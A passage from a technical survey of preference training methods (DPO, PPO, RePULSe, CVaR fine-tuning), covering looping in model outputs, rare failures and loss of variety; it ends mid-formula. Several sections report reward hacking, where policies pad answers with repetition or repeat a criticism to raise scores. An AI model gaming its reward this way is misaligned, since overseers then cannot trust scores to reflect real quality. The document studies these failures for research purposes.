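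SquaredPO mainly prevents the decline that DPO shows with repeated training. After one pass through the data, DPO's summaries beat those of the starting model 51.8% of the time, and SquaredPO's 50.8%. With more passes, DPO's rate fell to 45.0% and then 34.7%, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%. In the DPO run, 99.63% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21% for SquaredPO.

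### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Training on a DPO pair directly changes the probability of only the two answers in it. In the example of the three cities, no pair contains "Melbourne", so DPO doesn't directly make that answer less likely, even when it makes up 90% of what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning would sample "Melbourne" nine times out of ten, and if the reward model scored it low, the next update would make it less likely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that nothing in the DPO loss raises the probability of a good answer missing from the dataset, either.

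The KL penalty is also weaker in DPO than its derivation suggests. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss can be derived from a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. Reinforcement learning applies the penalty to the policy's own samples, so it would penalize "Melbourne" for becoming three times as likely. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the reward model gave overly high scores to some answers missing from the data, but PPO with the penalty still found the best policy.

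Developers can keep DPO's loss and replace the answer pairs during training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For chat, they sampled answers from a recent copy of the policy and paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. For mathematics, they used a program to check the results and paired right answers with wrong ones. The chat column shows wins against GPT-4's answers on the same benchmark, corrected for length.

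| Training | Maths problems right (%) | Chat wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new sampling model every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new sampling model every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Fresh pairs made a much bigger difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The chat answers also grew longer because the reward model favoured length, and the correction may not remove all of that advantage. In the mathematics runs with fresh pairs, the preferred answers did not become much less likely, and adding an imitation term did not help. But the new answers must be judged, so the method again needs a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic check. Developers usually fix the pairs in advance because human feedback is costly and slow, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*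 (2026).

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, also found a clear advantage for training on fresh samples over fixed data. Neither the quality of the fixed data nor its range of answers could explain this advantage alone. Policies trained on fixed pairs were better at identifying the preferable answer in a pair but worse at writing good answers. A loss that constrains only the gap between preferred and rejected answers would produce this result.

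Direct comparisons of PPO with DPO on fixed pairs have produced more mixed results. Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better in every test, from dialogue to programming contests. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that PPO did not improve on a variant of DPO that penalises any fall in the probability of the preferred answer. A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cites a comparison in which better preference data improved results by 8% and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by only 2.5%.

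## Loops inside a single text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) brought wide attention to looping, the repetition of text within one answer, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They found that always picking the most likely next token, or searching for the most likely whole text, tends to produce bland and repetitive writing. They proposed top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and picks at random among those.

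### Each copy makes the next more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured what happens once a sentence starts to repeat. They fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability it gave to each token in each copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

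After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than at their first appearance. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Even the random strings showed this effect, but it was stronger for sentences that were likely to begin with, which are the kind produced by always picking the most likely token. Only 0.02% of the sentences in the team's Wikipedia text repeat the one before, so the model's looping is not simply copied from human writing.

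Small increases in token probability matter because the model must repeat every token of a sentence to complete another copy. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.8, the model completes the next copy 11% of the time. At 0.95 it does so 60% of the time, and at 0.99 it does so 90% of the time. At 0.999 it writes about 100 more copies on average before the loop ends.

### How loops start

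Reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not what produces the first copy. The training text is one influence. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that GPT-2 models wrote more repetitively when their training text contained more repeated two-token sequences.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, link looping to steps that a model has not learned well. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps, and their training examples include going back to check or restart. The team trained small models on a puzzle with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. The training examples took the right branch 70% of the time and restarted 30% of the time. A model that has not learned which branch is right spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%, while restarting keeps its 30%. Restarting is then the most likely single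 action, so at temperature 0 the model restarts forever.

They also found loops when no step was hard to learn. If several steps are about equally good, a small error tilts the model towards one of them, and the error recurs whenever a similar choice comes up. In one example, a model working on a competition problem repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started over.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of getting identical loops from the Pythia models. In the first, they gave a model the opening 50 characters of ordinary sentences and always took the most likely token, which led to repetition for 82% of 16,000 sentences. In the second, they gave the model two copies of the sequence it had looped on, so that it only had to continue the pattern.

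The models produced the same text differently in the two cases. After ordinary openings, the looping tokens had high probabilities from the start, and many attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, each contributed a little. After the two copies, the probabilities started low and climbed steeply, and some heads worked against the loop. Two heads were active in both cases, but with ordinary openings they reached full strength only once the text contained two copies. One possible explanation, according to Mahaut and Franzon, is that a loop begins for one reason and then sets off a general tendency to copy patterns. A treatment for one cause may therefore miss another.

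### Recent models still loop

Loops have become less common in chatbots that answer directly, but they have returned in models that reason at length. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes.

| Model | Repeated digits (%) | Repeated statements (%) | Total (%) |
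|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0 | 1.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8 | 0.6 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoning | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 |

The last two models come from the same family, and the one trained to reason repeated statements about 60 times as often as the other. Claude and Gemini looped slightly less with reasoning switched on, so long reasoning does not always make loops more common. Neither looped at all on a mathematics competition or a set of graduate-level questions. Both are now old, and newer models may do better.

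In the statement loops, the models hit an obstacle in their reasoning, wrote more and more sentences beginning with words such as "But" and "Wait", and returned to the same ideas in different words. They then repeated the same text exactly, and their uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero.

Several studies found that small models are the most prone to looping. At low temperature, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 76% of answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 37% of answers from a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. Duan and colleagues, however, found no clear link with size on their tasks. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that repetition rises with the length of the reasoning, and that Qwen3.5-4B wrote its longest and most repetitive reasoning on the tasks where it performed worst. Larger commercial models can also loop, and *LZ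 Penalty* (2025) documents a case with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the programming tool Cursor.

### What a low score does to a looping answer

When the policy loops during reinforcement learning and the reward model gives the answer a low score, training lowers the probability of the whole answer. Huang and colleagues gave unfinished answers a fixed score of −1, which also penalizes loops that run to the length limit. Automatic checks also catch loops, because a model stuck in a loop never gives a final answer.

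Training applies the score to every token in an answer, even though a loop starts at a single token. Suppose an answer has 100 good tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, then a token with a probability of 0.3 that begins a second copy of a sentence, then 1,000 copied tokens with a probability of 0.999 each. With an advantage of −1, one sample lowers the logit of each good token by 0.4, that of the token that began the loop by 0.7, and that of each copied token by 0.001. The token that began the loop receives less than 2% of the total reduction.

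When a text gets a low reward because it loops, training can also penalize the good tokens in it. These undeserved penalties cancel out only over many samples, including some that begin the same way and do not loop. PPO's value model can target the penalty more precisely, but only if its predicted reward drops when the copying begins.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which wrong answers lost fewer points if they were longer, to encourage more thinking on hard problems. The model instead filled its reasoning with repetition. A penalty for repeated sequences shortened the answers and improved results on other tests. It worked best when the team applied it to the repeated tokens themselves rather than as one deduction for the whole answer.

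### Training on pairs with a looping answer

In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) tested whether DPO can reduce loops. They searched their archive for answers with two kinds of fault. A "cycle" was an answer that repeated text until it ran out of room. A "repetition" was a string of more than 20 characters that appeared at least seven times, or one of more than 100 characters that appeared at least twice in a row. They paired each faulty answer with a clean answer to the same prompt and marked the clean one as better, which gave about 40,000 pairs.

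They then kept only pairs in which both answers were about as predictable to the model being trained as its own writing. This left about 7,000 pairs for a seven-billion-parameter model and 6,000 for a 29-billion one. The test used prompts that tend to make these models loop.

| Share of answers (%) | 7B before | 7B after DPO | 29B before | 29B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 2.19 | 0.42 | 9.41 | 2.42 |
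| Repetitions | 11.7 | 3.55 | 20.43 | 8.71 |

The rates of looping fell by factors of 2.3 to 5.2. The prompts were chosen to provoke loops, so the rates overstate how often ordinary users would see one. The 29-billion-parameter model still repeated itself in almost 9% of its answers. The experiment did not compare DPO with other treatments.

In January 2026 the company Liquid AI described a similar approach for a small reasoning model that runs on phones. According to its *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, an AI judge normally chose the better and worse answers for DPO, but if one of the six sampled answers looped, the developers marked it as the rejected one regardless of the judge's score. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) also reports that DPO with rejected answers that repeated text 2, 4, 8 or 16 times significantly reduced all three kinds of repetition its team faced.

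In all three cases a rule, not a human rater, decided that the looping answer was worse. The results show that preference training can reduce loops when the training data contains correctly labeled examples of them, but not how often ordinary ratings would supply such examples.

### Treatments aimed at the repeated tokens

Other methods act directly on the tokens that repeat. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty to ordinary imitation training for each token that the model should not write next. In the basic version these are the tokens already in the text, apart from the correct next one. If the model gives such a token a probability *p*, the penalty is

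$$-\log(1 - p)$$

The penalty is 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 at a probability of 0.1. Xu and colleagues object that it also applies to necessary repetition, since a long article has to repeat names and set phrases.

Their own method, DITTO, targets whole sentences. It builds artificial examples by repeating one sentence many times, then trains the model to give each token a lower probability in each new copy. With *p*ₙ for a token's probability in copy *n* and λ for the fraction that should remain, the loss is

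$$-\log\big(1 - |p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}|\big)$$

If λ is 0.5 and a token's probability rises from 0.4 in one copy to 0.8 in the next, the target is 0.2 and the loss is 0.92. Xu and colleagues found that the method greatly reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) takes an approach closer to RLHF. It samples texts from the model, scores each one (for loops, by how varied its wording is), and sorts them into bands by score. The model learns to imitate the texts in each band when given that band's marker, with a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting version. To get less repetitive text, the software gives the model the marker for the best band. Like a reward model's score, the marker applies to a whole text, so it doesn't show where a loop began.

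Paech, Roush and colleagues developed final token preference optimization (FTPO) in *Antislop* (2025) to suppress overused phrases. FTPO resembles DPO but trains only on the last token of an unfinished text. Liquid AI adapted it to loops in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026). The company's software finds where a model began to repeat itself and marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected. The preferred tokens are up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions at that point.

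With Δ for an alternative's logit minus the rejected token's, the version of the loss in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, is

$$w \cdot \log\big(1 + e^{\,2 - \Delta}\big), \qquad w = \frac{2 - \Delta}{2}, \text{ kept between 0 and 1}$$

The loss is 3.05 when the rejected token leads by 1, 0.66 when the alternative leads by 1, and zero when the alternative leads by 2. A second term holds the logits of all other tokens close to their starting values. Unlike the first term, DPO's loss keeps pushing the rejected answer down however rare it becomes.

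On hard mathematics and programming prompts, Liquid AI's training cut the loop rate of an early version of its own 2.6-billion-parameter model from 10.2% to 1.4%. It cut Qwen3.5-4B's rate, measured with the model always choosing the most likely token, from 22.9% to 1%. Test scores rose because the models now reached answers that loops had prevented. Training for too long often created new loops, so the company stopped when the alternatives were ahead of the rejected token only 35% of the time. Removing the most common loops could also expose others, which a second round of training then reduced.

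The Jais 3 team applied the method to six models between SFT and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The table compares three of them with Liquid AI's phone model, which used DPO at the same stage.

| Loop rate (%) | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking (DPO) | 15.0 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Jais-3-0.9B (FTPO) | 31.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
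| Jais-3-32B (FTPO) | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Jais-3-375B (FTPO) | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The two companies used different prompts and ways of counting loops, so the table does not show that FTPO works better than DPO. Liquid AI also penalised repeated sequences during early reinforcement learning, which probably explains part of the final drop in its loop rate. The Jais 3 figures come from temperatures of 0.1 to 0.6. These are lower than the developers recommend and were chosen because loops are more common at low temperatures.

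SFT made looping worse in all six Jais models, raising the average from 8.2% to 13.8%. So imitating good answers does not prevent loops, even when the developers have filtered repetitive text out of much of the data.

### Penalties during sampling

Software can also discourage loops while the model writes, without any training. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token already in the text, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token appears. In the production study, a presence penalty reduced only one of the three kinds of repetition.

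Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, explain why such penalties can fail. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 removes every alternative once the looping token's probability reaches 0.9, so the model can no longer leave the loop by chance. A fixed penalty of 2 only raises this limit to 0.985, and each further copy can push the probability past it. Chen and Wang fed 11 open models up to 200 copies of various sentences and structured snippets. Under top-p sampling, between 71% and 100% of the samples, depending on the model and the kind of text, could not leave the loop during the last ten copies, while none were trapped without the cut-off.

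A popular alternative called DRY makes the penalty grow exponentially with the length of the copied passage. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A loop of short database records or list items therefore never builds up a large penalty. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between such marks.

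To close the gap, they also counted how many times the same continuation had occurred, which cut loops from 167 to 34 in 1,800 structured texts. None of the remaining loops ran to the length limit. DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Replacing DRY's length rule with this count avoided that loss, but the models then included fewer new items in lists.

*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues that adjusting token probabilities treats only the symptoms of mode collapse, a term it uses for both looping and sameness. Its method weakens self-reinforcing patterns in the model's internal activity during generation. With this method, the text stayed stable with much less randomness than ordinary sampling needs.

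### Whether reward models mark down repeated text

The reward model examined in the sparse-autoencoder study lowered its score for exact repeats, but only slightly for paraphrases. Other scoring systems have rewarded repetition. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) added copies of the last four tokens to good texts and found that several automatic quality measures gave the result a higher score. One of them, BARTScore, gave a set of translations an average score of −2.17, which rose to −1.65 after 30 copies were added. Such measures rely on the probability a language model assigns to the text, and repetition raises that probability. Reward models are trained on people's choices instead, but they start as language models, and their training data may rarely contain loops.

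Reinforcement learning can exploit such gaps. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) used reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. When the model was trained with two established types, the reward rose quickly while the answers became long and almost entirely repetitive, and accuracy collapsed. A third type, which estimates the chance that the solution so far will end in a correct answer, did not have this problem.

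AI judges can overlook repetition as well. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on a judge's rubric scores raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6. A version that compared answers in pairs and introduced the criteria gradually lowered it to 7.5. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to critique answers raised its reward by repeating the same criticism. The developers then told the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

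Explicitly penalizing repetition in the reward can reduce accuracy. *HAPO* (2025) subtracted from the reward the share of an answer's tokens that belonged to repeated three-token sequences. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5%, 8% and 9% on three mathematics tests. The penalty may have been too strong, and correct solutions often repeat sequences that short.

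## Why low-rated answers become rare but do not disappear

Reinforcement learning directly corrects only the answers that the policy samples, so it corrects low-rated answers less often as they become rarer. Their frequency therefore falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

### How the push fades

In the three-answer example, the exact training step had less effect on the worst answer as that answer became rarer. When training uses sampled answers, corrections become less frequent but not weaker. If a rare answer has an advantage of −1, sampling it once in a step of size 1 lowers its logit by about 1 and cuts its probability to about 37% of its previous value.

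An answer with a probability of 1% appears about five times in a batch of 512. One with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 2,000 batches, which was the length of Huang and colleagues' summarising run. Even if every prompt could produce that answer, a run of that length would have about a 37% chance of never sampling it.

The slowdown has a simple formula when a prompt has one good and one bad answer, each with its own logit. If the scores are *g* apart and the bad answer has a small probability π, an exact step of size 1 adds about 2*g* to 1/π. After *t* steps,

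$$\frac{1}{\pi_t} \approx \frac{1}{\pi_0} + 2gt$$

With a reward gap of 1, reducing a bad answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% takes about 450 training steps. Reducing it to 0.01% takes another 4,500, and each further tenfold drop takes ten times as long. The probability can fall faster in a real policy because corrections to similar answers carry over. But if training includes a KL penalty, the decline stops at the probability that best balances reward against the penalty.

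### One in a million, a billion times

Zhao and colleagues point out that a deployed model may handle billions of queries, so even a failure that happens once in a million answers is a large risk. It would happen about a thousand times in a billion answers.

Developers would probably not see a failure that occurs once in a million answers, because a test of 10,000 answers would miss it 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need to test about three million answers and find no failures.

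Top-p sampling removes most answers that start with a one-in-a-million token, but an answer can be rare without containing any rare token. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, has a probability of about one in a million. Top-p sampling at 0.9 can still produce this answer, because it never discards a token with a probability of 0.25.

### Training on the worst answers instead of the average

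Ordinary RLHF maximises the average score, so many good answers can outweigh a terrible one. Suppose one policy scores 2 on 99.9% of its answers and −10 on the rest, and another always scores 1.9. The first has the higher average, 1.988, so training would favour it.

Risk-averse methods replace the average score with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR at level α is the average score of the lowest-scoring fraction α of answers. At α = 1%, one-tenth of the first policy's worst answers are failures and the rest are ordinary, so its CVaR is 0.8. The second policy's is still 1.9, so training to maximize CVaR would favor the second policy.

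Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. The standard way to estimate the CVaR gradient uses only the lowest-scoring share of each batch and subtracts the cutoff score from each score in that share. Every advantage is then zero or negative, so the update makes bad answers less likely without directly making any good answer more likely. To address this, the team started from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. They also trained on whole batches at first, then gradually narrowed them to the lowest-scoring answers.

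Tests of the method used GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. With GPT-2, the method scored higher than ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative or toxic openings. But the scores came from automatic classifiers, and a high score did not guarantee that the text made sense. One review that called a film awful and its plot stupid went on to call the acting fantastic.

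Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that no single α suits every use. Medical or legal advice calls for a small α, which concentrates on extreme failures. Casual conversation and creative writing can use a larger one, because too much caution makes answers less helpful and less varied. The team trained a single policy that takes α as an input, so a developer can change the setting without retraining. They used an equivalent formula for CVaR:

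$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - r,\ 0)\big]\Big\}$$

The threshold η is the score at the edge of the worst share, and a small network learns to predict it for each prompt and each α. In the three-answer example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 1, 0 and −1, the worst half averages −0.4. The formula gives the same result with η at 0, since 0 − 2 × 0.2 × 1 = −0.4. Liu and colleagues found that building α into some of the model's weights controlled the model's caution more reliably than stating α in the prompt. They tested models with 70 million to eight billion parameters, and the single policy performed about as well as separate policies trained for each level of α.

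Both methods give more weight to bad answers that the policy samples, but they do not make it sample more of them. If the failure rate is one in a million, the worst 1% of a 512-answer batch, about five answers, almost certainly contains no failures. The method also discards 99 of every 100 samples at α = 1%.

### RePULSe: a model that looks for bad answers

Zhao and colleagues attack the sampling problem itself. Their method, RePULSe, trains a separate model, the proposal model, to produce the policy's low-scoring answers, and then lowers the policy's probability of giving them. The proposal model aims for the distribution

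$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-k\, r(x,y)}$$

where *k* is a positive number and ∝ means "proportional to". The formula resembles the ideal policy under a KL penalty, but the minus sign makes low-scoring answers more likely. The factor π keeps the search on bad answers that the policy might really give, rather than on arbitrary gibberish.

Suppose training has brought the probabilities of the three answers to 0.989, 0.011 and 0.00013. With *k* = 10, the worst answer accounts for more than 99% of σ, although the policy almost never produces it.

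Each training step has four parts:

1. The proposal model writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm weights each answer by its probability under σ divided by its probability under the proposal model, which corrects for the proposal model's imperfect match to σ.
3. The algorithm updates the proposal model to match σ more closely.
4. The policy samples its own answers, and the algorithm combines an ordinary RLOO update on those with a push away from the weighted bad answers.

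The policy's update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - w\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The number *w* sets the strength of the extra push. The best values were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values lowered the average reward too much, and lower values suppressed bad answers less.

The team trained the proposal model using the KL divergence with σ as the first argument. This direction heavily penalises the model for missing any kind of answer that σ contains, so it encourages the model to find many different failures rather than one.

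Training has to make every bad answer less likely. The team first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the proposal model's samples, with their average score as the baseline. If three bad answers score −9, −8 and −4, the average is −7, so the −4 answer has an advantage of 3 and becomes more likely. The policy soon learned to write answers that were bad but not the worst. Lowering the log-probability of every bad sample avoided this, and the team chose it over the unlikelihood penalty described earlier because that penalty has little effect on a token that is already rare.

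### What RePULSe achieved

In a small test, the team trained DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, on the single prompt "This man is a", with a toxicity classifier as the reward model and answers of at most two tokens. They counted an answer as bad if it contained any token from a fixed list, mostly swear words. Because the answers were so short, the team could compute the exact total probability of a bad answer, however rare, instead of estimating it from samples.

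PPO and RLOO reduced the probability of bad answers quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. This test had no KL penalty, and the trained policy rarely swore but repeated itself with phrases such as "member member", which the classifier scored as harmless. With a strong KL penalty, the answers were varied again, and RePULSe still gave fewer bad answers than the other methods for a similar average reward.

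The KL penalty forces a trade-off, because any policy that gives bad answers less probability than the ideal policy does must have a lower average reward after the penalty is subtracted. In the larger tests, the team therefore compared how often each method produced bad answers at the same average reward.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
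| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Bad answer | Scores below −5 (usual range −7 to 7) | Scores below −7 (usual range −10 to 10) |
| Test answers per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Repeated runs | 10 | 5 |

Both policies trained on 20,000 prompts, some harmless and some asking for harmful content. RePULSe gave a better trade-off than PPO, RLOO, or RLOO with extra penalties for low scores. In the smaller setting, the gain appeared only among policies that rarely gave bad answers. An automatic search for prompts that provoke bad answers also seemed to succeed less often against RePULSe, but this test covered only ten prompts.

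These results do not show that RePULSe can suppress one-in-a-million failures in practice, because a test of 50,000 answers would usually contain none. The reward model also defined what counted as bad, so any failure it missed was neither trained against nor counted in the results. In the smaller setting, many sample answers to harmful requests began by praising the question and stating that the model was an AI, and the 20-token limit then cut them off at the word "but". These answers scored above the threshold, but it is impossible to tell whether a refusal would have followed.

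RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, one from each model, which roughly doubles the computing time. The team gave every method the same total number of samples, so the RePULSe policy received half as many updates as the others. It still did better because the policies were already close to their best and the other methods gained little from their extra updates. With a weaker KL penalty, where training takes longer to settle, RePULSe did much worse than the methods with twice as many updates.

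Zhao and colleagues also warn that the proposal model may have too little to learn from if the starting model already gives very few bad answers. This could limit the method on the strongest models, whose failures are rarest. The proposal model is also trained to be harmful, so a capable one would be dangerous if someone stole or released it.

### Removing a behaviour or only using it less

A bad answer can become rare because the model can no longer produce it, or because it still can but rarely does. Tests on ordinary prompts give the same result in both cases, so researchers have looked inside the models.

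In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 write less toxic text. They had already found sets of weights, which they called toxic vectors, that steer the model towards toxic words. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. For every group of weights in the model, the cosine similarity between its values before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic vectors could still produce toxic text, but many tiny changes across the network were enough to avoid them.

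Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO works mainly by making the neurons tied to these toxic vectors less active. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested this by setting only these neurons in several pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect came from elsewhere in the network. This changes the explanation of how DPO avoids toxic text but does not contradict the finding that the toxic vectors remained.

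### Measuring how much the internal structure changes

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about looping and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour, using either SFT or DPO. They call DPO "reward optimization", but these runs used neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

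For each version of the model, the team recorded its internal activity on examples with and without the behaviour. A classifier picked out a few dozen neurons that best signalled the behaviour. The team then found the main directions in which the activity of those neurons varied together, and compared them with the directions in the original model. With *r* directions in each model and angles θ between matched directions,

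$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \cos^2\theta_i$$

An overlap of 1 means the two sets of directions span the same space, and 0 means they are entirely perpendicular. If two models have two directions each, one shared and one perpendicular, the overlap is 0.5.

The average overlap with the original model was 0.94 after DPO, 0.75 after SFT, and 0.65 after SFT followed by DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the structure behind a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the existing structure.

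| Training | Looping: overlap | Looping: repeated text | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, towards the behaviour | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| SFT, away from it | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| DPO, towards the behaviour | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| DPO, away from it | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

The behaviour columns weaken this conclusion. Training in opposite directions produced very different models with SFT but nearly identical ones with DPO. The DPO model trained to loop less repeated slightly more text than the one trained to loop more. DPO ran for only 60 steps, compared with 100 to 600 for SFT, and used a learning rate 20 times lower. It may have preserved the internal structure only because it hardly changed the model.

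The early sycophancy results support this. After six steps, the two DPO runs, which were trained in opposite directions, had identical overlaps of 0.95 and identical sycophancy measurements. Training had probably changed almost nothing by then, so most of the gap between 0.95 and 1 would come from reselecting the neurons for each version of the model. The final DPO overlap was only slightly lower, at 0.94.

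Replacing one of the 25 directions with a perpendicular one and keeping the rest would give an overlap of 0.96, and replacing two would give 0.92, which matches the looping figures. The paper's other distance measures also match these cases almost exactly. So for looping after DPO, the overlap seems to depend mainly on whether the classifier picked the same neurons again. A fairer comparison would train SFT and DPO until they changed the behaviour by the same amount and then measure the overlap.

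Other experiments in the same paper give better evidence that chat models keep the internal structure behind looping. The team strengthened activity along the looping directions in 23 public models, and every model repeated itself more. They also compared ten chat models with the pretrained models they came from and found that training had not consistently weakened the looping structure. In seven of the ten pairs, the chat model reacted more strongly to the intervention. This may be partly because some pretrained models already looped in about 90% of cases on this test, which left little room for an increase. The chat models had received several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ratings.

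### How a rare behaviour can return

A bad answer that training has made rare on ordinary prompts can still be common on unusual ones. Suppose that, by the odds rule, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer over a good one by *e*⁻⁸ on every prompt. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the bad one now appears about once in 3,000 attempts. On a prompt where the starting model was 1,000 times as likely to give the bad answer as the good one, the bad answer still appears about 25% of the time.

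The factor may also be weaker on prompts unlike those used in training, because its strength there depends on how well the correction carries over. If the factor is only *e*⁻⁴ on the unusual prompt, the bad answer appears 95% of the time.

Training for a new purpose can also accidentally make an old bad answer more likely again, because answers share weights. If the earlier training only made the model use a behaviour less, the model doesn't have to relearn it. Lee and colleagues measured tiny weight changes, which suggests that a small shift might be enough to bring the behaviour back. Wang and colleagues did not test for a return, but only 100 steps of SFT towards looping gave their model a much higher rate of repeated text.

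A KL penalty does little to keep bad answers rare, even when the corrected model is the new starting model. If a bad answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the increase adds about 0.001 × log 1,000, or 0.007, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, this lowers the policy's average score by 0.0007 points. SFT usually has no such penalty.

Whether training then corrects the problem depends on what the new stage covers. If the stage still includes the old prompts and reward model, the policy will sample the bad answer more often as its probability rises, and training will push that probability back down. If the stage consists only of mathematics problems with automatic checks, the policy never samples the bad answer, so nothing directly lowers its probability.

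## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training

Training that makes low-rated answers rare also tends to make the remaining answers more alike, which raters rarely ask for. Most studies find that chat models produce less varied outputs than the pretrained models they come from. Researchers have disagreed about which stage of training causes the loss and how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

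### Measuring sameness

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety within a prompt, which is how much answers to the same prompt differ, and variety across prompts, which is how much answers to different prompts differ. A chatbot that always suggests the name "Luna" for a kitten and "Biscuit" for a puppy has no variety within a prompt but some across prompts.

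To measure either kind, software has to judge how alike two texts are. The usual tool is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. For *K* answers with embeddings *e*, the embedding distance is one minus the average similarity of all pairs:

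$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. It puts them in a *K* by *K* table, divides every entry by *K*, and computes the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to one. When the answers fall into groups with nothing in common, the eigenvalues are simply each group's share of the answers. The score is

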